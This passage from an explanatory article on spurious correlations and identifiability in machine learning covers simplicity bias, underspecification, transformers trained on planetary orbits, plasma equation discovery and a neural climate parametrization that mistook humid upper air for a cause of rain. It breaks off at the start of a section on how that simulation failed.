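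A search algorithm chose that subset for its negative correlation. Salaudeen and colleagues guarded against a fluke by measuring the correlation on models that the search had not used and by checking randomly chosen subsets, which kept a strong positive correlation. Images that most models got wrong showed only a weak correlation, so difficulty alone does not explain the result. The size of the problem varied widely between data sets. In a task of recognising objects in sketches, the largest subset with a clearly negative correlation was only 6% of the images.

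### Simplicity bias

The best predictor uses the moisture probe because the probe is so informative. Training can also favour an input because it is easier to learn, even if it is less informative than the others, a tendency researchers call simplicity bias.

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built data sets in which they could measure this bias. A single threshold on the simplest kind of input separated the two classes. In a "five-slab" input, the classes alternated across five bands of values, so separating them took four thresholds. One data set had one single-threshold input and 49 five-slab inputs, and any one of the 50 was enough to classify every case correctly.

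The trained networks used only the simple input. Shuffling its values among the cases reduced their accuracy to chance, while shuffling the values of all 49 other inputs made no difference. When Shah and colleagues removed the simple input, the networks reached 100% accuracy from the same number of cases, which shows that they could learn the slabs.

The result was the same with images. Shah and colleagues stacked a handwritten 0 above a picture of a car for one class, and a handwritten 1 above a picture of a truck for the other. Four standard image networks classified these pairs perfectly from the digit and did not use the vehicle. Yet one of the four, GoogLeNet, could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when given only the vehicle pictures.

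In another experiment, the simple input was noisy, so a model using it alone could classify only 95% of cases correctly, while a model using any one of the complex inputs could classify all of them. The networks still relied on the simple input and got about 95% of new cases right. Simplicity bias made them less accurate even on data from the same source.

A likely explanation is that training reduces the remaining error in small steps. Learning to use a simple input removes most of the error early, which leaves little to drive the learning of anything harder. Shah and colleagues proved a version of this for networks with one hidden layer, showing that the weights on the simple input grow while those on a three-slab input barely move from their starting values.

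These data sets are artificial, and it is only a hypothesis that the misleading variables in real data are usually the simple ones. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) observe that earlier demonstrations used partly synthetic data because nobody had a general definition of a feature. They provide a definition and use it to establish simplicity bias, but only for networks with one hidden layer.

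A preference for simple explanations can also help a model work in new conditions. Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, prove that a rule depending on few inputs will carry over to new data if the old and new data overlap enough on the inputs that matter and the inputs the rule uses, however the other inputs change. A rule that uses a proxy can fail this condition, because the old and new data must then overlap on the proxy too. Simplicity also doesn't favor the cause over the proxy. In the rainfall example, the probe alone leaves an error variance of 0.22, so an analyst who wanted to keep just one input would keep the probe.

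### Underspecification

In the rainfall example, the single best predictor relies on the proxy. In other problems, many predictors are equally accurate. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models with similar held-out accuracy. For example, suppose a quantity W always equals X<sub>1</sub> in the training data. Then aX<sub>1</sub> + (1 − a)W makes the same predictions on that data for every value of a. The training data therefore cannot determine which a is right, and predictors with different values of a will disagree whenever W and X<sub>1</sub> differ.

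Even when a model's equations are right, the data may not determine its parameters. D'Amour and colleagues simulated an epidemic with a standard model in which β is the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease and D is the average number of days a person stays infectious. While almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only that difference. A disease with β = 0.3 and D = 10 grows at 0.2 per day, as does one with β = 1.2 and D = 1. But the ten-day disease will have about 30% of the population infected at its peak, and the one-day disease about 1.5%. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model to early infections, its forecast depended on the initial value of D they gave the fitting procedure.

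D'Amour and colleagues' example from genetics is closer to the problem of causes and proxies. A polygenic risk score predicts a trait by adding up the contributions of many genetic variants. Some variants are so strongly correlated that one with no effect can stand in for one that has an effect. The researchers built 1,000 scores for pressure inside the eye, each using different variants from the same correlated clusters. The scores performed about equally well on British participants in the UK Biobank, a large health database, but varied far more on participants whom the researchers classed as non-British. A score's performance in the British group only weakly predicted its performance in the other group, with a rank correlation of 0.135.

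The random numbers used to start training a neural network can affect how well it performs on data unlike its training data. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, that differed only in these numbers. Their accuracy on ordinary test images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation 2.4 points. Ten copies of a model that detects eye disease also varied more in performance on images from a type of camera not used in the training data.

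Copies of a model can differ in which proxies they use. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of the language model BERT to rate how similar two sentences are. The versions' ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.87 to 0.90. The researchers then tested how strongly each version associated professions with women or men. The correlation between these associations and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, so some versions relied on gender much more than others that were about equally accurate.

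Retraining a model with different random numbers can therefore reveal underspecification, but agreement between the copies does not show that the variables they rely on are causes. In the rainfall example, models fitted to any large sample would give the probe a weight close to 0.8. When many models are equally accurate, choosing one that relies on the cause need not reduce accuracy, whereas dropping the probe in the rainfall example multiplies the error variance by five.

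### Larger models and more varied data

Changing the data can change which predictor minimises the error, but making the model larger does not. Suppose half of the rainfall data come from the original set-up and half from an experiment in which someone set the probe at random. The best linear predictor for the pooled data is 0.875X<sub>1</sub> + 0.25X<sub>2</sub>, so the weight on the probe falls from 0.8 to 0.25. If only a tenth of the data come from the experiment, the weight falls to about 0.63. Varied data reduce the reliance on a proxy to the extent that they break its link with the outcome, and some reliance remains as long as the link holds in part of the data.

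Results from large models broadly fit this account. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) compares 194 models trained on images and text together. When only model size changed, larger models gained 2.6% on average on ImageNet, a standard image recognition test. On UrbanCars, which tests whether a model recognises cars in unusual surroundings, accuracy on the worst-performing group of images fell by 4.2%.

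*Chunky Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar result in Tülu 3, a family of language models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters fine-tuned on the same examples. All three sizes picked up accidental patterns from those examples, such as giving shorter answers in Malay and Indonesian. The smallest model did so most consistently, but there was no clear trend with size.

The evidence on pretraining, the broad training that comes before fine-tuning on a particular task, is more mixed. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) found that pretraining on larger image collections made models less vulnerable to misleading features, though fine-tuning undid part of the gain. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) tested CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions. CLIP correctly identified 88.3% of waterbirds shown against water and 70.1% of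 those shown against land. A model trained on 12 million pairs was less sensitive to the background, but it also had a different design, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the data.

The content of the training data may matter more than the amount, and variety in one respect need not make a model robust in another. In *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024), models trained on one dataset were more robust to unusual shapes, while models trained on another were more robust to unusual backgrounds and poses. Accuracy held up when backgrounds varied, which the study tentatively attributes to the wide range of backgrounds in the pretraining images.

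Some failures that look like reliance on backgrounds may have other causes. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) re-examined photographs of animals in common and uncommon settings. For two large models, the gaps in accuracy between the settings were about 10% and 6%, and isolating the animal from its background hardly changed them. The uncommon photographs may have been harder for other reasons.

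Models also rely on misleading patterns other than backgrounds. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) collects 124 such patterns from realistic questions about images. The 15 vision-language models tested, including the leading ones at the time, often relied on them. Fine-tuning on synthetic examples helped with unseen patterns but lowered the models' overall performance.

Combining several models is another option. In tests on artificial data, Shah and colleagues found that a group of separately trained networks still ignored every complex input. But *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that groups of small models outperform larger single models on data from new conditions, for both images and language. Both findings can hold if the members of a group rely on different simple features, because their errors then partly cancel even though none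 has learned the complex ones. Attempts to make the members differ more helped with images but not with language.

### When a proxy is the right choice

Someone who wants to know how wet the soil is should use the probe's reading, even though the reading doesn't cause the wetness. Leaving it out would make the estimate much worse for no benefit. Doctors likewise diagnose illnesses from symptoms, which are effects. Both uses are sound as long as conditions stay fixed and nobody intervenes on the inputs.

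Proxies can remain useful when conditions change somewhat. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested this on 16 prediction tasks, including diabetes, income and deaths in hospital. For each task, they used existing research to decide which variables caused the outcome, then trained some models on the causes alone and others on all the variables. In the diabetes task, they classified only 4 of 25 variables as clear causes and 6 as probable effects, such as high blood pressure and heart disease.

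Models trained on all the variables were more accurate in every task than models trained only on the causes, both on the population that supplied the training data and on a new one. Their accuracy also dropped no more than that of the cause-only models when they were applied to the new population. Adding known effects of the outcome to the causes improved accuracy in the new population. Methods designed to find stable causal relations, including the one Arjovsky and colleagues proposed, generally did no better than ordinary models trained on the causes.

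In theory, causal prediction gives the lowest worst-case error when inputs may change by any amount and the data include all the direct causes of the outcome. Nastl and Hardt argue that ordinary tables of personal data rarely meet these conditions, so they do not take their results to refute the theory.

*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (Machlanski, Riley and colleagues, 2025) re-examines three of the tasks with the largest gaps. Many of the supposed causes had an unstable relation to the outcome across populations, perhaps because of unmeasured confounders, while many of the other variables had a stable one. Under those conditions, a model that uses all the variables should perform best. In the paper's own simulation, such a model did perform best when the non-causal variables kept their relation to the outcome, but the model with only the cause did better when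 that relation changed sign.

In the rainfall example, the probe's noise variance must grow more than sixfold before rainfall alone predicts better than the original predictor. If the variance of e<sub>2</sub> rises from 0.25 to v, the original predictor has an error variance of 0.04 + 0.64v. This stays below 1, the error variance of rainfall alone, until v passes 1.5. Setting the probe at random is a much larger change than that.

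Using a model can change the conditions that made a proxy reliable. D'Amour and colleagues cite a network for diagnosing skin cancer that relied heavily on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The ink was informative, partly because the doctors may have known things the photographs did not show. But a clinic that used the network to help diagnose lesions would photograph many of them before any doctor had marked them.

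## Predicting motion correctly from a false law

The models in the previous section went wrong by relying on variables that were not causes. A model can also learn a false law from the right variables and data with no confounder. This can happen when several laws fit the data equally well, or when the training task does not require the true one. Physics is a good place to study this problem because researchers can simulate data from a known law and check which law a model recovers.

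### One orbit, two laws

Yuan and Liu (2026), in *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?*, give a simple example. A body moves around a fixed centre at distance r. Under an inverse-square law, like the Sun's gravity, its acceleration towards the centre is 1/r². Under a spring-like law, it is r. In these units, both accelerations equal 1 when r = 1.

A body moving in a circle of radius r at speed v needs an inward acceleration of v²/r. At distance 1 and speed 1, this acceleration is 1, which both laws supply. A body that starts at distance 1, moving sideways at speed 1, therefore follows the same circle with the same timing under either law. Even an endless, noiseless recording of its motion would be consistent with both laws, and a model could predict every future position correctly from the wrong one. Any weighted average of the two laws also produces this circle, so there are infinitely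 many other candidates.

The laws give different accelerations at other distances. If the body starts at rest at a distance of 2, it accelerates inwards at 1/4 under inverse-square attraction and at 2 under the spring law. After 0.4 units of time, it will be at a distance of 1.980 under the first law and 1.842 under the second.

Suppose the instrument's readings have normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the investigator picks the law whose prediction is closer to the reading. The investigator will be wrong if the noise exceeds half the difference, 0.069, in the wrong direction. Averaging the readings from n releases divides the noise by √n, so the probability of picking the wrong law is

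$$P(\text{wrong}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{\sqrt{n}\times 0.138}{2\times 0.1}\right)$$

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. This gives about 25% after one release and 1.5% after ten. Recording more circular orbits would leave it at 50%, the same as guessing.

The number of releases needed to bring the error down to 1% depends heavily on where the body starts and when the investigator measures it:

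| Starting distance | Time of reading | Difference between predictions | Releases needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.018 | 679 |
| 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.083 | 32 |
| 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.035 | 179 |
| 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.138 | 12 |
| 2.0 | 0.6 | 0.304 | 3 |

Some experiments cannot distinguish the two laws. For example, if the investigator releases the body from rest at a distance of about 1.03 and takes one reading at time 0.6, both laws predict the same value, so repeating the experiment would not help.

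Yuan and Liu also prove a general theorem about when an investigator can recover the true law from a family of candidates using a list of permitted experiments. With enough measurements, the investigator can recover it to any chosen accuracy, whichever candidate it is, if and only if every two candidates give different average readings in at least one permitted experiment. The theorem assumes that the true law belongs to the family, that the noise is normal with a known spread, and that a finite list of laws can approximate the whole family as closely as desired. It accounts for the measurements needed but not the computing, so it shows that recovery is possible but doesn't provide a practical method.

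If two laws agree in every permitted experiment, neither more data nor a larger model can guarantee an error below a certain minimum. For the two orbit laws, the squared difference between the accelerations, averaged over distances from 1 to 2, is about 1.24. With only the circular orbit to learn from, no method can guarantee an average squared error below a quarter of that, or 0.31. Always answering with the midpoint of the two laws gives the same guarantee without any data.

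We can also tell the laws apart without an experiment, by observing a second body in a circular orbit at a distance of 2. Under the spring law, orbits of every size take the same time, while under inverse-square attraction the larger orbit takes 2<sup>1.5</sup>, or about 2.8, times as long. But a larger set of candidate laws could include some that agree at both distances, and separating those would take further observations.

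### When data single out a law

The same problem arises with waves. Suppose a quantity u varies with position x and time t, and a recording shows a single wave, u = sin(x − t). This wave satisfies both of the following equations:

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} = -\frac{\partial u}{\partial x}, \qquad \frac{\partial u}{\partial t} = \frac{\partial^3 u}{\partial x^3}$$

Under the first equation, all waves travel at speed 1. Under the second, shorter waves travel faster, and a wave half as long as the recorded one would travel at speed 4. A recording that also contained the shorter wave would show which equation was right. *IDENT Review* (2025) describes a general result for linear equations with constant coefficients. The equation can be identified from two snapshots of the system if and only if the recording contains enough waves of different lengths.

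An investigator may also be unable to recover a law because the sensitivity of the instrument is unknown. In another of Yuan and Liu's examples, a quantity x follows the equation dx/dt = −x + gu, where u is an input that the investigator controls and g is the strength of its effect. For example, x might be how much warmer a room is than its surroundings, and u the power of a heater. The investigator sees only y = cx, where c is the sensitivity of the thermometer. If cg = 1, then dy/dt = −y + u, whatever g is. A heater that is twice as strong, with a thermometer that is half as sensitive, gives exactly the same readings. The investigator therefore can't find g by varying the heating, but can find it by taking a reading at a known temperature, which gives c and therefore g.

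*Structural functional identifiability and model discovery in differential equation models* (2026) gives a similar example with two interacting quantities, only one of which is measured. The interaction depends on an unknown function f of the hidden quantity. Shifting the zero point of the hidden quantity, and shifting f to match, leaves the measured quantity unchanged, so the data cannot determine f. If f meets some mild conditions, the data can still determine the rate at which the measured quantity decays, so part of a law may be identifiable when the rest is not.

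What researchers can learn from a single recording depends on what they assume about the law. *Identifiability Challenges in Sparse Linear Ordinary Differential Equations* (2025) cites a result that one complete, noiseless trajectory is enough to identify almost every linear system, but notes that sparse systems, in which few of the quantities influence each other, differ from dense ones in this respect. *Identifiability Analysis of Linear Ordinary Differential Equation Systems with a Single Trajectory* (2021) groups linear systems that produce the same trajectory from the same starting point. Many systems can share a trajectory if the motion covers only part of the available space. For example, if two quantities decay independently and one of them starts at zero, it stays at zero, so researchers cannot determine its rate of decay from the recording.

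For nonlinear laws, the assumptions matter even more. *ODEFormer* (2023) summarises the results for a single changing quantity. One trajectory is enough to determine the law if the law is an analytic function, meaning roughly that its values on any short interval fix its values everywhere. If the law only has to be smooth, one trajectory is essentially never enough, because a smooth function can take any course outside the range the trajectory covered. These results assume a continuous recording without noise, and little is known about noisy measurements at separate times, which instruments usually provide. *Symbolic recovery of PDEs from measurement data* (2026) cites a recent finding that a system's equations are in general discoverable only when the system is chaotic. A likely reason is that chaotic motion keeps visiting new states, whereas a circular orbit repeats the same ones.

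Even when the data and reasonable assumptions are enough to identify a law, a flexible model may not find it. In *Do Tabular Foundation Models Know Physics?*, Tenachi, Hezaveh and colleagues (2026) tested four neural networks pretrained to fill in missing entries in tables. On data from 316 physical equations, these networks generally predicted better than six methods trained separately on each data set. The researchers then gave them 200 noiseless points from a damped oscillation, like that of a swing coming to rest. All four matched the oscillation where they had data, but beyond that range their predictions flattened out within about half a period. A short formula for a damped oscillation would fit the same points and predict the later motion correctly.

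### A transformer trained on orbits

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a model that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's law of gravitation. They simulated planets orbiting many different stars under Newton's laws and recorded the positions at intervals of either a week or six months. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters, the type of neural network behind most language models, to predict the next position. The training data contained 10 million sequences totaling 20 billion tokens, most of them coordinates sorted into 7,000 bins along each axis.

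The model predicted orbits in new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999. One step ahead, its mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that assumes the planet stays where it is. At 100 steps ahead, it was still about 1,000 times smaller.

The training data ruled out a spring-like force because they included orbits of many sizes and shapes. But predicting a planet's position does not require knowing the force on it. Johannes Kepler described the orbits as ellipses long before Isaac Newton explained them with a law of gravitation. Newton's law can also be used for problems that Kepler's description cannot, such as calculating the force itself.

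Vafa and colleagues developed the inductive bias probe to find out which kind of knowledge the model had. A model's inductive bias is its tendency to extrapolate in some ways rather than others when it has few examples. In Newtonian mechanics, a system's future depends on its state, which consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. If a model has learned this and is given a few examples of a new quantity that depends on the state, it should extrapolate by giving similar answers for orbits in similar states and different answers for orbits in different ones.

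For the probe, the researchers made 100 small data sets, each containing 100 examples of a different weighted sum of the state variables. They fine-tuned a separate copy of the transformer on each data set and collected its answers for new orbits. For each pair of orbits, they compared the similarity of the transformer's answers with that of answers from an "oracle", a simple model that received the true state. The transformer did poorly, often giving similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in very similar states.

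The researchers also tested the model on the force itself. They fine-tuned it on the true forces at 1% of the points in our own solar system's orbits, and its predictions for the other points were poor. They then fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in a larger set of 10,000 simulated systems. To see what law its predictions followed, they used symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits given numbers. The formula could include the two masses, m<sub>1</sub> and m<sub>2</sub>, and the distance r. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m<sub>1</sub>m<sub>2</sub>/r². The search returned a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems:

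| Sample | Force proportional to |
|---|---|
| 1 | $\left(\sin\left(\frac{1}{\sin(r-0.24)}\right)+1.45\right)\times\frac{1}{1/r+m_2}$ |
| 2 | $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ |
| 3 | $\cos(\sin(0.48/m_1))$ |
| 4 | $\sin(r+8569.2+1/m_1)$ |
| 5 | $\cos(\cos(e^{m_2}))$ |

Three of the five formulas do not contain the distance. For comparison, the researchers used an oracle that predicted the force from the two training examples with the most similar true states. The same search recovered Newton's law from the oracle's predictions in all five samples, so the search can find the law when the predictions are good enough.

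The transformer probably does not contain five separate laws. A search for a short formula always returns one, even when the predictions follow none, and in that case the result depends on which points the search uses. It is safer to conclude that the fine-tuned model's forces do not follow Newton's law or any other simple law.

The comparison with the oracle is also uneven. In the main simulations, the star hardly moves and the planets do not pull on each other, so a planet's mass has almost no effect on its path. Newton's law makes the force proportional to that mass, so nobody could calculate the force from the positions alone. The oracle, however, received the masses directly. The study reduces this problem in two ways. The fine-tuning data included two true force values from each test system, which is enough to work out the effect of the masses in that system. Vafa and colleagues also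 trained a model on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, whose motions together reveal both masses. The resulting formula was still wrong, with the force proportional to m<sub>1</sub>/e<sup>r</sup>.

The failure probably occurs because training on a prediction task only rewards distinctions that affect the predictions. Vafa and colleagues found evidence for this in the board game Othello, where two different boards can allow the same next moves. Models trained on records of games almost always predicted legal moves. When the researchers fine-tuned a model to reproduce the board, it often produced a wrong board that allowed the same legal moves as the true one. Similarly, on the inductive bias probe, a transformer was better at telling apart boards with different legal moves (0.63, where 1 is perfect) than boards with the same legal moves (0.46).

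The researchers also ran a small test on three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). They gave each model a planet's positions at 450 times and the strength of the force at 10 of those times, then asked for the missing values without saying that the numbers were forces. Most of the results were poor, but much stronger models have since replaced these three.

### Short and long memories

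Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Kepler to Newton* that the transformer failed because of how its designers set it up. They changed three things, beginning with the bins. Each bin starts with its own random list of numbers, so the network has no initial information about which bins are adjacent. In the model that Vafa and colleagues released, the best linear formula for recovering a coordinate from its bin's numbers had an R² of only about 0.86. A circular orbit became a blurred cloud in the network's representation, and an inverse-square law is hard to calculate from inaccurate distances.

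Liu and colleagues therefore gave their transformers the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Small errors now built up, because each predicted position becomes an input for the next prediction, and eventually the planet fell into the sun or flew away. Their second change was to add random noise to the past positions during training, which made the models much better at recovering from errors. With a suitable amount of noise, models using ordinary coordinates predicted orbits better than models using bins, whatever the amount of training data.

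These models still represented orbits mainly as ellipses. The third change was to limit how many past positions the network could use. Newton's law needs only two, because the next position is approximately

$$\mathbf{r}_{i+1} \approx 2\mathbf{r}_i - \mathbf{r}_{i-1} + \mathbf{a}(\mathbf{r}_i)\,(\Delta t)^2$$

where **r**<sub>i</sub> is the current position, Δt is the time step and **a** is the acceleration due to the sun's gravity. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line at constant speed, and the last term bends it towards the sun.

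To see what the networks had learned, Liu and colleagues used linear probes. A linear probe is a regression that predicts a known quantity, such as the force, from the activity inside a trained network, without changing the network. They compared a model that could use two past positions with one that could use 100:

| | Two positions | 100 positions |
|---|---|---|
| R² for the force | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
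| R² for the shape of the ellipse | about 0.9 | 0.998 |
| Long-range forecasts | Less accurate | More accurate |

Intermediate memory lengths gave intermediate results. The model that forecast best did not represent the force best. Liu and colleagues explain that ellipses are less sensitive to noise. A model with two positions must estimate the planet's velocity from the difference between them. With the study's time step of 0.2, an error of 0.01 in each position would typically cause an error of about 0.07 in the velocity. A curve fitted to 100 positions averages out such errors.

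The difference could matter after an intervention, such as a rocket pushing the planet onto a new orbit. A prediction based on the force and the latest two positions would soon be right again, while an ellipse fitted to positions from before and after the push would be wrong. Liu and colleagues speculate that models which represent the mechanism will cope better with unfamiliar conditions.

Their task was also easier than the one Vafa and colleagues set. All of their orbits had a sun of the same mass, so position alone determined the acceleration. Vafa and colleagues used stars between 0.5 and 5 solar masses. A two-step memory would not be enough for that problem, because two positions do not reveal how strongly an unfamiliar star pulls, and a model would need at least a third. The study still shows that a general-purpose transformer can learn to represent forces.

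### What linear probes can show

A high R² from a linear probe shows that a network's activity contains information about a quantity in an easily read form, but not that the network uses that information to make its predictions. Vafa and colleagues point out that when probes can recover several possible descriptions of the state from the same network, they do not show which one the network uses. In Liu and colleagues' data, the strength of the force is always exactly 1/r², so a probe for force is also a probe for that function of distance.

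Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that their probes found the force because they knew to look for it, which they could not do with an unknown law. They add that the network does not output an equation, so someone would still have to extract one, for instance by symbolic regression.

A probe can recover the current state perfectly even when a model's dynamics are wrong. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, showed this with a simulated cart and pole, where a controller moves the cart to swing the pole upright. They gave the controller an exact description of the current state but added noise to the model's predictions of the next state. The probes' R² stayed at 1 because the current state was still available to them, but predictions over 30 steps became less accurate and the controller performed worse.

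Testing a relation between several quantities can provide stronger evidence than reading off a single quantity. *JEPA-Anything* (2026) describes a model trained on simulated orbits without physical labels. Its internal frequencies were proportional to orbit size raised to the power −1.4991, almost exactly the −1.5 of Kepler's third law. However, an orbit's frequency is visible in the recording, so a model could represent it accurately without representing a force.

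Probes have an advantage over fine-tuning because they leave the network unchanged. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that the tests by Vafa and colleagues damaged what they were meant to measure. Internò's group repeated the orbit experiment and applied linear probes to the network before any fine-tuning. The probes recovered the inverse-square relation under conditions outside the training range, with a correlation above 0.90. After fine-tuning, the correlation fell to about 0.05. The fine-tuned network discarded quantities that change along an orbit, such as speed and distance, and relied on constants such as mass.

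They also found the opposite error in a simulation of an exploding star. The original models predicted the star's behaviour poorly, and the linear probes accordingly failed to recover its internal energy. But methods that fine-tuned the network gave high accuracy scores, apparently because the network learned the answer during the test.

These findings weaken the claim that the transformer had learned nothing about Newton's law. But researchers often fine-tune pretrained models for new tasks, and if fine-tuning destroys the inverse-square relation, the adapted model will still give false forces. Liu and colleagues' finding about the bins is compatible with the new result. They examined the numbers that enter the network, while Internò and colleagues examined its internal activity, where later layers may have reconstructed the distances.

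### A ninth term in a plasma equation

Methods that produce readable equations can also recover false laws. In *Embedding physical symmetries into machine-learned reduced plasma physics models via data augmentation*, McGrae-Menge, Pierce and colleagues (2025) studied simulations of a plasma, a hot gas of charged particles. The simulations followed individual particles as magnetic field lines broke and rejoined, a process that drives solar flares. Tracking every particle takes a lot of computation, so physicists often use equations for averages such as density, momentum and energy.

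The researchers tested whether sparse regression could recover ten of these equations, which are already known from theory. This method starts with a list of possible terms and tries to fit the data with as few of them as possible. One of the energy equations has eight terms, but the regression consistently added a ninth, with a coefficient of −0.2298.

The extra term had a correlation of −0.399 with the errors that remained after the regression had fitted the other terms, so including it improved the fit. The correlation was specific to this plasma as seen by an observer at rest in the simulation. In relativity, the same laws hold for all observers moving at constant velocity, even though they measure different speeds, densities and fields. McGrae-Menge and colleagues therefore tested the term by calculating what observers moving at up to about three-quarters of the speed of light would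 have measured, and requiring one set of coefficients to fit all the observers' data. The correlation weakened to −0.204, and the regression returned the correct eight terms.

The equation for density shows why this works. In one dimension, the true equation is ∂n/∂t + ∂(nv)/∂x = 0, where n is the density and v the velocity of the flow. Suppose a regression replaces the coefficient of the second term, which should be 1, with an unknown λ. An observer moving at a low speed β measures a velocity of v − β and finds that the left side of the equation equals

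$$\frac{\partial n}{\partial t} + \lambda\,\frac{\partial (nv)}{\partial x} + \beta\,(1-\lambda)\,\frac{\partial n}{\partial x}$$

The first two terms are what an observer at rest would find. The third is an additional error that grows with the observer's speed and disappears only when λ = 1. If the data include fast-moving observers, a wrong coefficient produces large errors.

Across the ten equations, the average error in the coefficients fell from 1.34% with data from the observer at rest to 0.15% with data from moving observers. Adding moving viewpoints also helped more than adding measurements from the observer at rest. For the density equation, eight measurements from the observer at rest gave an average coefficient error of 0.257, and 1,000 gave 0.032. Adding 56 views of the original eight measurements, calculated for moving observers, reduced the error to 0.001.

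The researchers next looked for a formula for the electrons' pressure along the magnetic field in terms of simpler quantities, which theory does not supply exactly. With data from the observer at rest, the regression found a seven-term formula that included the squares of two velocity components. This formula cannot be right, because observers moving at different low speeds measure different velocities but the same pressure. Adding data from moving observers produced a six-term formula without any velocities. The false terms disappeared when the observers' speeds ranged up to 0.4 times the speed of light, but not when they were limited to 0.1 times.

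During the period that supplied the training data, the false formula was slightly more accurate than the formula without velocities. Later in the same simulation, the false formula became much less accurate because the correlation between pressure and velocity no longer held. At those later times, the formula without velocities was more accurate than the standard theoretical formulas the researchers tried. Neural networks trained to predict the pressure also improved when they were trained on data from moving observers.

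The researchers calculated all of the moving observers' data from the original simulation, so including these observers added an assumption about which laws are possible, not new measurements. In this case the assumption is among the best tested in physics, but it can only rule out terms that violate it. A false term that looked the same to every observer would fit all of their data equally well, and removing it would take a different assumption or data from a different plasma.

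## A climate model component that mistook an effect for a cause

A false relation can do more damage when a model's output becomes part of its next input. Climate models calculate how the atmosphere changes over a short time step, then start the next step from the result. In one such model, a neural network treated moist air high in the atmosphere as a cause of rain, although it is mainly a result of rain, and the simulation broke down within days.

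### Why coarse models need a formula for clouds

Global climate models divide the atmosphere into columns, typically 25 to 200 km wide, and store one value of temperature, humidity and wind for each level of each column. Storm clouds are much narrower. Vapour condenses where the air is saturated, and a column can contain several storms while its average humidity is well below saturation. A model that produced rain only where the average humidity reached saturation would leave out these storms. Modellers therefore add a formula, called a parametrization, that estimates the combined effect of the unresolved clouds from the column's average state.

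A finer grid would reduce the need for such a formula but would require far more computation. Going from 160 km to 4 km multiplies the number of columns by 40², or 1,600. If the time step shrinks in the same proportion as the grid spacing, the calculation takes 64,000 times as long.

Brenowitz and Bretherton (2019), in *Spatially Extended Tests of a Neural Network Parametrization Trained by Coarse-graining*, used a short 4 km simulation to train a network to supply the formula at 160 km. The simulated world was a band of ocean 20,480 km long and 10,240 km wide, warmest along the equator. They took 80 days of output, saved every three hours, and averaged it over blocks of 40 by 40 cells, which gave about 5.2 million examples of a column 160 km wide.

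The simulation did not record the clouds' effect on each column separately, so they calculated it as a remainder. If q is the humidity at some level, then

$$\frac{\partial q}{\partial t} = \left(\frac{\partial q}{\partial t}\right)_{\text{coarse winds}} + Q_2$$

The left side comes from the averaged 4 km data, and the first term on the right is the change that the 160 km model's own winds would produce. For example, if the winds alone would add 3 g of water per kg of air in a day, but the humidity rises by only 1 g/kg, then Q<sub>2</sub> is −2 g/kg per day. Q<sub>1</sub> is the heating, calculated as a similar remainder. The network had to predict both at every level from the column's humidity and temperature profiles, the sea surface temperature and the incoming sunlight.

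### High humidity as a sign of rain

Rising air in tropical storms carries water to the upper troposphere, the top of the layer where most weather occurs. In the averaged data, this water disappeared in about three hours, so humidity there depended almost entirely on how much water the rising air had just delivered, and that amount followed the rainfall below. High humidity was therefore an excellent proxy for a storm, as the moisture probe was for wet soil in the earlier rainfall example.

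To see how the network used this proxy, Brenowitz and Bretherton calculated the derivative of each output with respect to each input, starting from the average state of the air at the equator. This table of sensitivities is called a linear response function. The most striking sensitivities were to humidity near 200 millibars (mb), a pressure found about 12 km up. Adding 1 g/kg of water there made the network dry all lower levels by more than 10 g/kg per day. Air that high is far too cold to hold 1 g/kg of vapour, but at the same rate an extra 0.01 g/kg would produce more than 0.1 g/kg of drying per day. The network's heating also depended strongly on this humidity.

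They compared the table with one that the atmospheric scientist Zhiming Kuang had published in 2018. Kuang's sensitivities came from changing the steady sources of heat and moisture in a cloud-resolving model, which is an intervention. The principle is simple. Suppose f is a small added source and x is the change in the temperature and humidity profile once the model has settled. In the new steady state, the clouds' response to x must cancel the source, so Mx + f = 0, where M is the table of sensitivities. Repeating this with enough different sources, and collecting the sources in a matrix F and the changes in a matrix X, gives

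$$M = -F X^{-1}$$

In Kuang's table, heating at each level depended mainly on the air below it, and moistening did too, to a lesser extent. This makes physical sense because storm clouds start low and grow upwards. The air above also had some influence, since falling rain evaporates on its way down, but the table showed nothing comparable to the network's dependence on the air near 200 mb.

Scientists had made a similar mistake without machine learning. Some older parametrizations calculated rain from the rate at which winds brought moisture into a column of air. Brenowitz and Bretherton cite a 1994 argument by Kerry Emanuel and colleagues that these schemes confused cause and effect, because the heat released by rain draws the moist air in. The schemes also produced unrealistic storms the size of a single grid cell.

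### How the simulation failed

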